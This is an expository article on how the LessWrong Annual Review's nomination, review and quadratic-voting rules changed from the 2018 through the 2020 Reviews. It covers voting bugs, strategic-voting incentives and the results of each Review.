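# How the LessWrong Annual Review's nomination and voting rules have changed

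## What the Review is for, and how posts reached the first ballot

LessWrong is an internet forum and group blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and the *LessWrong FAQ* describes its members as people trying to hold true beliefs and reach their goals effectively. Since late 2019 the LessWrong team, which builds and moderates the site, has run an Annual Review, in which users look back at the posts of an earlier year, argue about them and vote on which have lasted. Each Review is named after the year its posts were published, not the year of the vote. The first, the 2018 Review, ran from November 2019 to January 2020. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020) opened the second in December 2020.

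Readers on LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes a user's writing receives add up to that user's karma. Karma affects how much the user's own votes count. On the scale that jimrandomh and other users have described, a strong upvote adds 1 point to a post if the voter has no karma, 6 points if the voter has 1,000 karma, and the maximum of 16 if the voter has 500,000. The team required 1,000 karma to take part in two of the first Review's three phases, nominating and voting.

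### Why upvotes were not enough

Raemon (2019), the team member who pushed the project through, made the case for it that November in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*. Authors on LessWrong earned comments, upvotes and citations, and Raemon argued that comments and upvotes nudged people toward clickbait and controversy. A careful post often drew few comments, because it left readers little to criticize or because criticizing it took more effort or expertise than most of them had. It then slid off the front page and people forgot it.

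The team already "curated" posts, or picked them out for promotion, but Raemon did not think this was much of a reward. The team curated a post only if it thought the post made a good point, which Raemon did not consider a high bar. If it had required exceptional rigor, writing and usefulness all at once, however, it would have curated almost nothing. So Raemon wanted a level above curation for posts that other people had closely reviewed and that the author had most likely rewritten at least once. The model came from habryka, another member of the team, who had described how new work in physics goes into journals, and whatever proves true and important ends up in the textbooks from which the next generation learns. LessWrong had plenty of places for early brainstorming but nothing like those textbooks.

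Raemon argued all this from experience of the site and offered no figures. Users later compared each post's karma with its total in the 2018 vote and found a correlation of 0.36, or 0.43 without a post that many voters had marked down because of who wrote it. This is weak support for the idea that karma and hindsight measure partly different things. Typically only 10 to 20 people voted on a post, and the site had changed its karma rules in the middle of 2018, so noise and the rule change could explain some of the mismatch between karma and votes.

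Raemon was unsure about most of the design, including whether the crowd or a few trusted thinkers should judge posts, and had heard many complaints that academic peer review was thankless, uneven and political. Raemon was most confident about the delay before posts were reviewed. In *Some open questions and meandering thoughts* (2019), a comment thread about what reviewers should do, Raemon traced the idea to a blog post's argument that the Oscars should go to films several years after release, preferably about ten, when people know which ones they still like. A ten-year delay would have meant reviewing posts from LessWrong's early golden age, and a five-year delay would have meant reviewing a period when little of interest appeared, so Raemon settled for one year. One commenter was already revisiting shelved ideas for posts, since anything published before the end of December would be reviewed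 a year sooner. Raemon was amused and replied that if other people did the same, the site would have accidentally recreated the Oscar season.

Raemon gave the Review three goals.

1. Better long-term rewards for authors. The team promised $2,000 in prizes to the authors of the top three to five posts, and a printed book with a copy for everyone in it. Print had a second use: since nobody can easily correct a book, authors would have a reason to clean up their old work first. Raemon had in mind posts that began as thinking out loud and had since become the best reference on their subject.
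2. A "best of 2018" collection, online and on paper, for readers who do not follow the site from day to day. Raemon guessed at 10 to 50 posts, printed with the best of the reviews. The team would choose them, using the public process as its guide.
3. Common knowledge of what the community thinks, meaning that members know where the others stand and know that the others know it too. A high score could mean that everyone agreed with a post or only that they found it an exciting hypothesis, and the comments showed the views of a vocal minority.

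### Nominations

The first phase ran from November 20 to December 1, 2019. Any user with 1,000 or more karma could nominate a post from 2018 by writing a comment that described how it had been useful to them over the long term. One nominator wrote, "I have definitely linked this more than any other post." Another listed habits that a post had led them to adopt or consider, such as never sharing a password with a close friend.

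Raemon got stuck when trying to nominate posts, not knowing what standard to apply, and guessed that others would have the same trouble. The advice that followed was to nominate anyway, since people could start with a short nomination, expand it later, or retract it if they had second thoughts. Many nominations stayed short, which the team later counted among the nomination phase's faults.

The announcement asked only for "sufficient" nominations, without giving a number, because Raemon wanted 50 to 100 contenders and did not know how many people would take part. Once nominations were coming in, Raemon set the minimum at two, reasoning that there is a real difference between one person liking a post enough to say so and two people doing it.

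*LW Team Updates* (2019) reported shortly after the nomination phase closed that 34 people had made 204 nominations, covering 98 posts by 49 authors. Of these posts, 74 had the required two nominations, and the figure rose to its final value of 75 a few days later. LessWrong had published more than 2,000 posts in 2018, so fewer than one in twenty received any nomination, and the second-nomination rule removed about a quarter of those. Far more posts were therefore excluded for lack of a first nomination than for lack of a second. The 34 nominators made up about 8% of the roughly 430 people with enough karma to nominate. Only about 130 of those eligible visited the site in a given week, and the number of nominators was about a quarter of that.

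A commenter in Raemon's thread questioned whether long-standing members should have this role. Raemon had said that the Review would focus the site's arguments on ideas that several such members wanted the community to endorse. The commenter replied that LessWrong exists to find ideas that improve reasoning, and that what its regulars want to endorse is only a proxy for that. The commenter was worried about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. Raemon agreed that the law applied and asked whether anyone had a process that would get closer to the truth, adding that the team had discussed the current one for about three weeks and that it could probably be better. The objection applies most strongly to the nomination phase, because a good post that the nominators overlooked could not enter the Review later, while a bad post they let through could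 still get a harsh review or a negative vote.

Authors could withdraw a nominated post. They could also leave it in and warn that they would have no time to revise it, though it might then be featured less prominently in the book.

### Reviews

For the second phase, the team dropped the karma requirement and invited every user to write reviews. Reviews appeared as comments under the post, and reviewers could edit them later. The team hoped the reviews would help authors revise their posts before the vote, help voters decide, and give later readers a record of which posts were solid and which were doubtful.

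Raemon's announcement suggested that reviewers ask how the post had been useful, how it connected to the wider intellectual landscape, whether it was "epistemically sound" (roughly, whether its claims and reasoning held up), how the author could improve it, and what work should follow. *The Review Phase* (2019), the team's guide for reviewers, described three kinds of review. In the first, reviewers reported their personal experience with the post's ideas, and the team was keen for authors to do this with their own posts. The second was similar to a book review, putting the post in context and offering other explanations. In the third, the "epistemic spot check", the reviewer tested a few claims that had definite answers, without judging the whole post.

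A review of Scott Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* is an example of what the team wanted. Alexander asked whether LessWrong's readers had profited from hearing about Bitcoin early, and relied partly on a survey in which 15% of a group of them had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency. The reviewer liked the idea but faulted the analysis, because readers can't tell whether 15% is a lot without the figure for a comparable group, such as people in Silicon Valley.

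Raemon saw that "review" covered several jobs. A reviewer might uphold the site's standards, advise the author, or explain where the post fitted among other ideas. Different posts also needed different checks. If a post taught a technique, for example, somebody should find out how many people had tried it and whether it worked. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom Raemon consulted, suggested giving reviewers a separate text box for each role, but in the 2018 Review they had one comment box.

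To encourage people to write reviews, the team offered up to $2,000 in prizes, which its own members could not win. About a year later, it paid awards of $100, $200 and $300, plus $50 each to two people for their part in the discussion. The book was another motive. One user explained that a bad post would normally get a downvote or no response, but that a bad post with several nominations for a printed "best of" needed a rebuttal, even if writing one was unpleasant.

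### Changes along the way

The team adjusted the plan as it went, starting with its advice to reviewers. It first asked them to say whether a post belonged in the book. About a week in, it asked them to focus instead on giving other people information to judge by, because reviewers who set out to judge posts were writing less useful comments.

The team then changed the timetable. On December 31, when reviewing was due to end, it extended the phase to January 13 and admitted that it had been "pretty silly" to expect much work from people traveling for the holidays. In the same notice, it scheduled voting to overlap with reviewing, with both ending on January 13. The team planned to publish a snapshot of the tally halfway through so that users could respond with new reviews and change their votes. Raemon later recalled two reasons for the overlap: the team still wanted more reviews and thought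 voters might write some, and voters might want to revise their votes after reading the reviews. Voting did not open until January 8, and the team moved the end of both phases to January 19.

| | Plan of November 2019 | As run |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating | November 20 to December 1 | Same dates |
| Reviewing | December 1 to 31 | Early December to January 19 |
| Voting | January 1 to 7 | January 8 to 19 |
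| What a post needed to reach the ballot | "Sufficient" nominations and at least one review | Two nominations |

The last row records a change that the team seems to have made without announcing it. Under Raemon's plan, a post would go to the vote only if somebody had reviewed it, though Raemon added that the voting details were unsettled. By December 20, the team's ballot proposal, *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019), would have users vote on every nominated post, and when the vote opened, the team put all 75 on the ballot. Only "most" of the 75 had received at least one review by the end, according to the team's closing report, *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020). The review requirement therefore cannot have been in force, and voters judged some posts that had nominations but no reviews.

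The ballot would probably have been much shorter if the team had kept the rule and the original deadline, because reviews came late. Users had written 72 reviews when voting opened on January 8, according to the team's post that day. A few days later, after a user asked whether there was a shortage, a team member counted 82 reviews by 32 people, including 24 that authors had written about their own posts. The team member calculated that 20 to 25% of the active users with 1,000 karma had contributed, and was pleasantly surprised by the number of reviews, because even the optimists on the team had prepared to write them all themselves. The final count was 207 nominations and 120 reviews, with the reviews written by 39 users. Two-fifths of the reviews therefore arrived during the vote. The team had hoped the overlap would have this effect, although a deadline alone might have done the same.

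Fewer authors seem to have rewritten their posts. *2018 Review: Voting Results!* says "many" updated theirs with new thinking or clearer explanations. A month later, Raemon could name at least four people who had deliberately done so for the Review. Two of them, including Raemon, worked for LessWrong.

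## Quadratic voting in the 2018 and 2019 Reviews

The team first planned a simpler vote than the one it held. Raemon announced in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, in November 2019, that users with 1,000 or more karma would rate each post from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or higher would mean that the voter would be happy to see the post in the "best of 2018" collection, and a 10 would mean that the voter could imagine nothing better. The team would publish the average ratings, and perhaps a second set that gave more weight to voters with more karma.

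On December 20, Ben Pace, another member of the team, proposed quadratic voting instead, in which each extra vote for the same option takes more points than the one before. Pace had been thinking about it for only a few hours, and wrote *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* mainly so that people who knew more could explain where it would go wrong. The team would build it if nobody raised a serious problem within seven days.

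### The price of a vote

Each voter had 500 points to spend. The first vote on a post cost 1 point, the second cost another 2, and the nth cost another n. A voter who gave a post n votes, or a vote strength of n, therefore paid

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 points.

In Pace's example, a voter gives three posts strengths of 5, 8 and 1, which use 15, 36 and 1 points, or 52 in total. The strongest vote anyone could give a post was 31, which used 496 points, because 32 would have used 528. Negative votes used as many points as positive votes of the same strength, so −4 and 4 each used 10.

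Pace explained that the price of each extra vote rises because, if every vote cost the same, people would put all their votes on their favorite post. With a rising price, other posts start to look like better value. Pace suspected that any rising price would do, but a commenter explained why the exact rule matters. Voters keep buying votes for a post until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. If the nth vote costs n, someone who values one post nine times as much as another will buy about nine times as many votes for it. If the nth vote cost n², they would buy only about three times as many, which would understate the difference.

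Pace could divide the points among all 75 posts in about 20 minutes. Raemon needed two hours of hard work, and thought most people would find the system too complicated. The team therefore added an easier first step, which Raemon described on December 31 in *Voting Phase UI* (2019). Voters would first sort the posts into five buckets, worth −1 to 3: No, Neutral, Decent (renamed "Good" by the time of the vote), Important and Crucial. The team included only one negative bucket because its own trials had turned up few posts that anyone would want to mark down heavily, and voters could still do so in the second step.

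In that step, the voter pressed a button and the software converted the buckets into vote strengths. Only the relative positions of the posts counted, so putting all of them in Crucial had the same effect as putting all of them in Good. The software assigned whole-number strengths and typically used 80 to 90% of the 500-point budget. On Pace's ballot it used 416 points. Voters could stop there or adjust the strengths by hand until they had used all 500.

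If a voter sorted only a few posts, the software scaled up their votes, but at most sixfold. A No started at 4 points, so a voter who put one post in No and ignored the rest would spend at most 24 points, enough for a strength of −6. One voter spent 465 points to give a single post −30, and a commenter later wondered whether the software had inflated a casual No. The team could be confident that the vote was deliberate because scaling alone could not have produced it.

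### Doubts about the method

Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist who had written one of the 75 nominated posts, was skeptical at first. He argued that the mathematical case for quadratic voting assumes that each voter acts strategically and alone. Without factions, most people vote honestly, so there is little strategy to guard against. Factions coordinate their votes, and he thought quadratic voting resisted this no better than other methods, and perhaps worse. He expected every fix to create two new problems. Quinn was about 70% confident in each step of this argument and put the chance that the proposal was a bad idea at 50%.

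A group has an advantage because each voter's first few votes on a post use the fewest points. One person who gives a post 30 votes uses 465 points, while ten people who give it 3 votes each use 60 points in total. In reply to Quinn, one commenter cited *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, in which the economist Robin Hanson raised a similar worry. The commenter also pointed out that some kinds of collusion could not happen in the Review. The team knew who the voters were, so nobody could vote under several names, and nobody could add posts to the ballot to drain other people's budgets. That left vote trading, in which people agree to support each other's favorites.

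Quinn came to support quadratic voting after finding it harder than expected to think of something better. He called the Review "nearly the ideal use case" because the voters were engaged and nerdy, they mostly respected each other and shared values, and the team wanted to build a community as much as to pick the best set of winners. He still suggested offering plain scores as an alternative, scaled so that people who used them had as much influence as everyone else. The buckets came close to this. Another user, Clay S, called quadratic voting "a very bad idea" and recommended score voting, but gave only a link in support.

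Another objection was that choosing posts for a book would distort the voting. People buy votes in proportion to how much they value a post only if each extra vote does as much good as the last. Once a post is sure of a place in the book, more votes for it are wasted, so a sensible voter will spend the points elsewhere. The commenter who raised this feared that the *Embedded Agency* series, on how to reason about agents that are part of the world they act in, would score lower than it deserved. Voters who kept spending points on a safe post would also be giving an advantage to those who moved theirs. The commenter tried to estimate how much this would matter with 500 voters, but could not finish the calculation.

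In the end, a post from that series, *Embedded Agents*, came first. The team also published the whole ranking, which gave voters some reason to support a post that was already safe. After the next Review, one user raised a similar worry in the comments on *2019 Review: Voting Results!* (2021). The user had found it hard to decide which posts to review without knowing the vote totals, and thought a strong post could have missed the book if everyone had assumed it didn't need their votes.

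### The 2018 result

Of the 430 users with enough karma to vote, 59 (14%) voted. The median post received votes from 17 people. According to *2018 Review: Voting Results!*, two or three people casting moderate votes, or one person with a very strong opinion, could change a post's total by 10 to 15, enough to move it about ten places. The team considered the ranking accurate to within about ten places, and more reliable at the very top.

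Voters disagreed about nearly all the posts. Each had at least five positive votes, and all but one had at least one negative vote. The exception was *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski.

Pace had admitted in advance that many users could not judge research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Twenty posts on the ballot were about AI. Pace trusted voters to rely on people whose judgment they respected, and was not too worried about some good alignment work missing out, since it could have its own books. When a reader asked how specialists would have voted, the team separately counted the ballots of people who used the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. These voters ranked *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?* in their top ten, but it was not in the top 15 of the main vote.

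The team also made three mistakes in running the vote.

- **The order of the list.** For the first half of the voting period, everyone saw the posts in the same order, with the least-nominated first. A user called gjm pointed out that the posts at the top would get more attention, and that this would usually help them, since few posts were bad enough for most voters to mark down. Ruby, a member of the team, found that 15 to 30% more people had voted on the first 15 or so posts than on those elsewhere in the list. The team then gave each voter a separate random order.
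- **A ballot of 10,000 points.** The voting page showed how many points a voter had spent, in red if the number was over 500, but it let them carry on. The team had planned to scale down any ballot that went slightly over. Scaling this one down would have turned most of its votes into zeros, and the team could not tell what the voter would have wanted instead. It discarded the ballot without knowing whose it was or which posts it affected.
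- **Free negative votes.** The software put negative strengths straight into the formula n(n + 1)/2. For a strength of −1, this gives −1 × 0 / 2, so the vote cost nothing. A −2 cost 1 point when it should have cost 3, and a −5 cost 10 when it should have cost 15. At the correct prices, 18 voters had gone over budget, and the team weakened each of their negative votes by 1. This moved a few posts by one place and a smaller number by two or three.

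The last mistake recurred a year later, when a team member opened the 2019 vote without the correction and noticed only after two days. By then one person had filled in a whole ballot, and was puzzled to find it over budget when they hadn't changed any votes.

### Keeping the average near zero

After the 2018 results came out, a user realized that people could have voted using fewer points. Subtracting 1 from every vote on a ballot, including the zeros, keeps the gaps between posts the same and so does not affect the ranking. But the positive votes then take fewer points, and the voter can use the points saved to widen those gaps. Another commenter replied that the problem was "far worse than that", and that voters should have kept the average of all their votes as close to zero as possible.

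The commenter imagined a ballot of 50 posts, with five votes of 10 and 45 of zero. Lowering every vote by 1 gives five votes of 9 and 45 of −1. The commenter assumed that a vote of strength n uses n² points, a common simplification of quadratic voting, and calculated that the change saves 50 points. Under the Review's actual rules, the saving is much smaller.

| Cost of strength n | Five posts at 10, 45 at 0 | Five posts at 9, 45 at −1 | Saving |
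|---|---|---|---|
| n² (the commenter's version) | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| n(n + 1)/2 (the Review's rule) | 275 | 270 | 5 |
| The Review's rule with the free negative votes | 275 | 225 | 50 |

Under the Review's rule, lowering a post from 10 to 9 frees 10 points, and lowering a post from 0 to −1 uses 1. Lowering every post by one therefore frees 50 points from the five favorites and uses 45 on the other 45 posts. With four favorites, the same change would free 40 points and use 46, so the ballot would take more points even though its average moved closer to zero, from 0.8 to −0.2.

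The advice works better for people who spread their points more widely, as many voters did. In 2018, about 71% of votes were neutral, so the average voter took a position on roughly 22 of the 75 posts. Positive votes outnumbered negative ones by nearly five to one. Suppose a voter gives 20 posts a strength of 6 and leaves 55 at zero, which uses 420 points. Lowering every vote by 1 reduces the total to 355, or 65 fewer points. With the free negative votes, the reduction would have been 120 points.

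Authors also had an incentive to mark down all other posts, since this would help their own, which they could not vote on. The commenter admitted to subtracting 2 from every vote, partly for this reason, and doubted that anyone else had done so.

A member of the team replied that about ten people had not spent all their points, so most voters were probably not thinking about efficiency. The team member still wanted the natural way of filling in a ballot to be the efficient way, because otherwise the results would favor people who enjoy working out voting strategies. Another commenter wanted a positive vote to keep meaning that the voter liked the post, and a negative vote that they disliked it. The commenter who had raised the problem preferred slightly confusing results to results spoiled by strategic voting.

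The 2019 ballot had a button that did the subtraction for the voter. One person reported that it lowered all their votes by 2. Their votes ranged from −3 to 6 and averaged 0.39, compared with a range of about −1 to 8 the year before. Voters no longer had to work out the subtraction themselves, but votes became harder to interpret because a −2 could now come from someone with no opinion of the post. A post's 2019 total therefore means something different from a 2018 total.

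### The 2019 ballot and its voters

The 2019 ballot also had "quick note" buttons, which voters could press to agree with a ready-made remark about a post. Raemon had suggested something similar a year earlier, with remarks such as "I appreciated this post's rigor". The aim was to separate how useful a post was from how well it was reasoned. The team had considered using a scale for each, but someone who tried this on the 2018 posts gave nearly every post the same score on both, with only a few standing out as better or worse reasoned than they were important. Buttons let voters point out those exceptions without rating every post twice, and the team could count the responses, which was hard to do with the written comments on the 2018 ballot.

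The larger change was that *The LessWrong 2019 Review* opened nominating and voting to anyone who had registered before 2019, whatever their karma. The team set this cutoff because it wanted to know which posts had affected people over the long term, and people who joined later had not been there when the posts came out. Anyone who had been reading LessWrong at the time without an account could ask the team for the same rights.

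A post needed two nominations to enter the review phase and at least one review to reach the ballot. Users could still add a post by reviewing it during the vote, though people who had voted early might not see it. Individual nominations had more than doubled since the year before. Halfway through the Review, a user started *Review Voting Thread* so that people could request reviews of particular posts. It counted 121 nominated posts but only 51 reviews. In the end 116 posts reached the ballot, so the review requirement seems to have excluded very few.

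The team published two tallies, one of all ballots and one of ballots from users with 1,000 or more karma. When choosing posts for the book, it expected to give about 70% of its attention to the high-karma tally and 30% to the other. A voter's karma determined which tallies their ballot entered but did not multiply their votes. Everyone had 500 points, so a voter with 50,000 karma had no more say than one with 1,000, unlike in everyday voting on the site. The team had mentioned weighting the tally of all voters by karma, but only as a possibility.

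The 70:30 split was only a rough guide. Applied as a formula, it would add 70% of a post's total from high-karma voters to 30% of its total from all voters. High-karma ballots would count in full because they are in both totals, and other ballots would count for 30% as much.

The 2019 Review had 88 voters, up from 59 in 2018, when only users with 1,000 or more karma could vote. Of the 88, 61 met that threshold, so nearly all of the growth came from the 27 people whom the old rule would have excluded. High-karma users still cast 69% of the ballots, so even the tally of all voters mostly reflected their opinions. Each voter also had to spread the same 500 points over 116 posts instead of 75.

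habryka, who wrote part of *2019 Review: Voting Results!*, had worried that people would lose interest after the first year and was relieved that they had not. habryka was also encouraged that the results again had little correlation with the posts' karma, though noise could explain some of this, as it could in 2018.

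## The 2020 Review: votes replace nominations

The LessWrong team dropped nominations for the third Review, which began in late 2021. Raemon had described the problems with them almost two years earlier in *Reviewing the Review* (2020), a retrospective on the first Review, the 2018 Review. Raemon thought it had been worth the effort and worth repeating, but had several complaints about how it had worked.

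### What Raemon wanted to fix

Raemon had hoped nominators would explain in detail why a post was good, but most wrote little and saved their fuller thoughts for the review phase. Reasons sometimes helped other people decide whether to second a nomination, though they were often unnecessary. At the very least, Raemon wanted a more prominent button for seconding nominations.

The 75 nominated posts seemed about the right number, but were more than people could easily think about at once. A few people had written most of the reviews, and a couple of them said it felt like work. One of Raemon's ideas was to assign each user ten random posts. Writing ten serious reviews would be hard, but most people could think about ten posts long enough to vote on them, so Raemon leaned toward having reviewing and voting overlap completely.

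Raemon also worried that people had ranked the posts by prestige more than by truth or usefulness. The main evidence was the total score of −140 for *Affordance Widths*, an average of about −2.4 across all 59 voters. In a comment on *2018 Review: Voting Results!*, Raemon called the post's model basically true, though not good enough for the book, and doubted that voters would have scored it so low without knowing who wrote it. A post with important ideas by another unpopular author might be scored low for the same reason.

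One person who had marked the essay down replied that they had deliberately counted the author's reputation. They found the essay "merely mediocre" on its merits, but had taken the question to be whether it belonged in a "Best of 2018" collection, all things considered. They read it as a justification of the author's own behavior and thought including it would send a bad message to women and other vulnerable people interested in LessWrong. They offered to vote differently next time and asked for a separate process for raising such concerns.

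Raemon answered that the voter had done nothing wrong, because the team had asked for a single vote covering everything. The team did this because, if it had told people to judge only the quality of the reasoning but still used the results to choose the book, people who followed the instruction would have lost influence to strategic voters. Raemon still thought the ranking had mostly followed truth and usefulness, since people on LessWrong tend to gain prestige by being right and useful. The exchange supports Raemon's explanation of the −140, but it is weak evidence about the other 74 posts.

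Raemon proposed replacing the vote with a survey that would ask separate questions about each post:

- Have you thought about its ideas in the past year?
- Do the ideas seem important?
- How good is its reasoning?
- Should it appear in a public "best of" book?
- Should it appear in a journal for people who already know the background?

The team did not adopt the survey. It came closest with the "quick note" buttons on the 2019 ballot, which did not replace the single vote.

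The 2020 Review did not adopt Raemon's proposal for a separate Alignment Review either. Raemon thought research on AI alignment needed a different process, perhaps one that covered work published outside the Alignment Forum. In Raemon's preferred version, the forum would host the review, and researchers at organizations such as OpenAI and DeepMind would take part, if only by filling in a short survey. Raemon wanted to avoid an obvious ranking because the stakes were higher than on LessWrong and people might again sort the work by prestige.

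A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group, objected that the forum represented only one of two very different approaches to AI safety. By the researcher's count, only two people at CHAI, one at OpenAI and one at DeepMind were really part of the forum, although CHAI alone had about ten graduate students. If the forum's users rated work from the other approach, their ratings would be a poor guide to its usefulness, but newcomers might believe them. Another commenter saw no harm in one school of thought listing the papers it found valuable, since anything said in public can mislead a non-expert. The CHAI researcher mostly accepted such lists and was more worried about rankings and reviews. The researcher also expected most outsiders to decide that taking part wasn't worth their time.

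### Preliminary votes

The 2019 Review still required two nominations for each post. In *The 2020 Review* (2021), Raemon announced that preliminary votes would replace them. Anyone who had registered before 2020 could cast one, either on the post itself or wherever it appeared in a list. One positive vote put a post on a dashboard, where other users could vote on it too, and one review put it in the final vote. A single user could therefore get a post onto the final ballot with a vote and a short review, which had taken at least two people under the 2019 rules.

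One of Raemon's two reasons for the change was the growing number of posts. The first Review had considered 1,500, according to the announcement, while LessWrong published 3,000 in 2020. By the earlier count of more than 2,000 posts for 2018, the increase was at most about 50%. The team would publish the results of the preliminary vote so that reviewers knew where to start. Reviewers could examine the posts near the top, defend any they thought ranked too low, and ignore those everyone found "meh".

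The other reason for the change was that nominations and reviews often repeated each other. Two people would write nominations saying that a post was good for the obvious reasons, and then a third would have to write a review agreeing with them. But one person who tried the new pages found writing a review more intimidating than writing a nomination, and thought authors would miss hearing from later readers who had liked their work. Raemon wrote a few short reviews in the style of nominations to get people started.

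To jog voters' memories, the team added a page that listed every 2020 post a user had upvoted. One user said that it turned preliminary voting from "super inconvenient" to "convenient". The page also gave karma votes a new role in a process that Raemon had designed partly to correct for them. Voters would start with the posts they had upvoted, and the final voting page also put those posts at the top. But the list could also count against a post. The user who called the page convenient had strongly upvoted many posts they had since completely forgotten, and took this as a sign that the posts were forgettable. Another user rarely voted on anything, so the page didn't help them.

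*2020 Review: The Discussion Phase* reported that 402 posts had received at least one upvote in the preliminary vote, about four times as many as users had nominated in 2018. About 30% of them got a review. The review requirement had excluded very few posts in the 2019 Review, but now it excluded most of them, leaving reviewers to decide which posts went further. The final ballot had about 120 posts, almost the same as the year before, so replacing nominations with votes did little to reduce the number of posts voters had to consider.

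Raemon gave people another reason to write reviews by changing the order of posts on the dashboard. Posts with at least one review came first for anyone who had not yet voted on them, so even a short review would bring a post more attention. One user said reviewing was more fun and much easier than in earlier years because the voting page worked like an inbox.

### Importance instead of fitness for a book

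Raemon also asked voters to judge how important an intellectual contribution each post had made. Officially, people had previously been voting on what to put in a book, which made it hard to reward work that was important but tedious to read or far too long to print. Now the team would decide how to reward posts after the vote. Some posts might suit an anthology and others a textbook, while a dull but valuable piece of empirical work might get an honorable mention and prize money. The team had not yet decided whether to print another set of books.

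This dealt with part of the prestige problem, since voters no longer had to ask whether a post would embarrass LessWrong in print. But each vote still combined several judgments into one number. A user who asked what a negative vote meant was told that the post was some combination of misleading, harmful and unimportant. The voter who had marked down *Affordance Widths* because of the message it would send could still have voted the same way by judging it harmful.

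### Seven buttons

Each post had seven buttons, which replaced the buckets and hand-adjusted strengths of earlier years: −9, −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. A 1 meant the post was good, a 4 meant it was quite important, and a 9 meant it was extremely important. Each voter still had 500 points, and the formula for how many points a vote used had not changed, so a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45.

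The strongest possible vote on a post therefore fell from 31 to 9. In 2018, five people could have given a post a total of −140, which would take at least 16 people with the new buttons.

Voters could also go over budget, and the software would shrink their votes to fit. As *2020 Review: Final Voting* (2022) explained, it divided the cost of every vote by the same amount, so that the total came to 500, and then worked out what strength each reduced cost would buy. If a vote's reduced cost is c points, its new strength is

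n = (√(1 + 8c) − 1)/2.

If a voter gives twenty posts a 9 and ten posts a 4, the 9s use 900 points and the 4s use 100, for a total of 1,000, twice the budget. The software then halves the points for each vote. A 9 drops to 22.5 points, which gives a strength of about 6.2, and a 4 drops to 5 points, which gives about 2.7. Halving a vote's points reduces its strength by less than half because each step up in strength takes more points than the one before.

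| Ballot | Points before scaling | Strength of each vote as counted | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven 9s | 495 | 9 | 99 |
| Fifty 4s | 500 | 4 | 200 |
| Twenty 9s and ten 4s | 1,000 | 6.2 and 2.7 | 152 |
| Forty 9s | 1,800 | 4.5 | 181 |

A voter who rated forty posts extremely important thus had little more effect on each post than a voter who rated them quite important. This treated overspending more leniently than in 2018, when the team threw out the 10,000-point ballot.

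Unlike in 2018, though, the software did not scale up small ballots. Someone whose only vote was a 1 spent 1 of their 500 points, and the other 499 had no effect.

### Whether to bring back finer votes

Raemon had introduced the buttons for the preliminary vote and was not sure whether to keep them for the final one. In the announcement, Raemon planned to test this by rounding each 2019 vote to the nearest 1, 4 or 9 and seeing whether the results changed much. If they did not, there would be little point in asking people to spend hours fine-tuning their points. Raemon raised the question again during the review phase, in *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, but neither that post nor the guide to the final vote reported a result from the test.

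Raemon did not think a second voting system was worth the extra complexity, given how people were using the buttons. By then 175 users had voted, 112 of them at least twice and 73 at least five times. Most had spent far less than 500 points, and few votes were negative. Raemon was happy for people to vote only on the few posts they had an opinion about. The votes also seemed to show how good people thought each post was, whereas the 2019 votes had felt more like an arbitrary way of sorting posts.

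These figures also mean that the quadratic rule had no effect on most ballots. As long as a voter stayed under 500 points, each score counted as entered. In practice, most voters were using score voting, which some users had recommended two years earlier.

Several people still wanted finer-grained votes. One expected the two systems to give similar results but valued the practice, arguing that new voting methods will never reach elections or government unless people use them when they get the chance. The same user thought precision mattered more as the number of good posts grew. Another had only a "weak desire" for quadratic voting, but could think of few other places where they cared enough to vote and had the energy to learn a new system. Raemon agreed that experiments with voting were worthwhile but was unsure how much this one added. The team had used quadratic voting to choose topics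 for a retreat, and Raemon could not say it had worked much better than simple averaging.

Another user objected that quadratic voting was confusing and that 1, 4 and 9 were simple. Raemon was not convinced that the buttons were actually simpler. With quadratic voting, people had to deal with the complexity at the start, while the buttons hid it, since the true value of a vote depended on how many others the voter had cast. In the end, Raemon kept the buttons.

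### Cheap negative votes

The buttons brought back an old problem in a new form. A user complained in the comments on *2020 Review: Final Voting* that a −1 used so few points that voters would do better to give one to every post they hadn't upvoted than to raise their 1s to 4s. Giving a −1 to nearly all of the 122 posts on the ballot would use about 122 points and leave three-quarters of the budget for positive votes. If the mildest negative vote were −2, the same tactic would use about 366 points and leave about a quarter. The user thought making −3 the mildest negative vote, at 6 points each, would remove the problem.

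Voters who were not using their whole budget could use the tactic without reducing their other votes. For example, a voter who gives twenty posts a 4 uses 200 points. Marking the other 102 posts −1 brings the total to 302, still under the limit, and increases each favorite's lead over those posts from 4 to 5.

Raemon had seen the same incentive and would have preferred a single negative button set at −4. At 10 points each, marking down a hundred posts would use twice the budget. The change would also remove two buttons that few people pressed, and Raemon wanted to add another positive one to separate two grades of "medium" post. Raemon left these changes for the following year to avoid altering the system halfway through. One user disagreed, arguing that the team should first decide whether to reward posts that many people mildly liked or posts that divided opinion. If the team wanted mild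 consensus, the user argued, the incentive to give everything else a −1 was desirable.

Few people can have used the tactic. It takes about 120 votes to fill a ballot, and the average voter cast about 14.

### Two winners

According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, 121 of which got at least one review, and 211 people cast 2,877 votes. The ballot actually had 122 posts. A reader noticed that the results left out *Circling as Cousin to Rationality*, which had come 105th, and pointed out that it was posted at 2:16 a.m. Central European Time on January 1, 2020. A team member suspected that different parts of the site's code had used different time zones.

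The number of voters more than doubled, from 88 in the 2019 Review to 211, but the two figures probably reflect different levels of effort. When Raemon counted 175 voters, 63 of them had cast only one vote. The preliminary phase and the final vote used the same buttons, so the 211 may well include people who voted only once, weeks before the final vote. In the 2018 Review, the average voter took a position on about 22 of 75 posts.

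For the first time, the two tallies had different winners. *Draft report on AI timelines*, about when very powerful AI might arrive, came first among voters with 1,000 or more karma and had a large lead among Alignment Forum users. *microCOVID.org*, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, was the clear winner among all voters. One commenter was not surprised, since they expected high-karma users to favor technical alignment posts more than other readers did.

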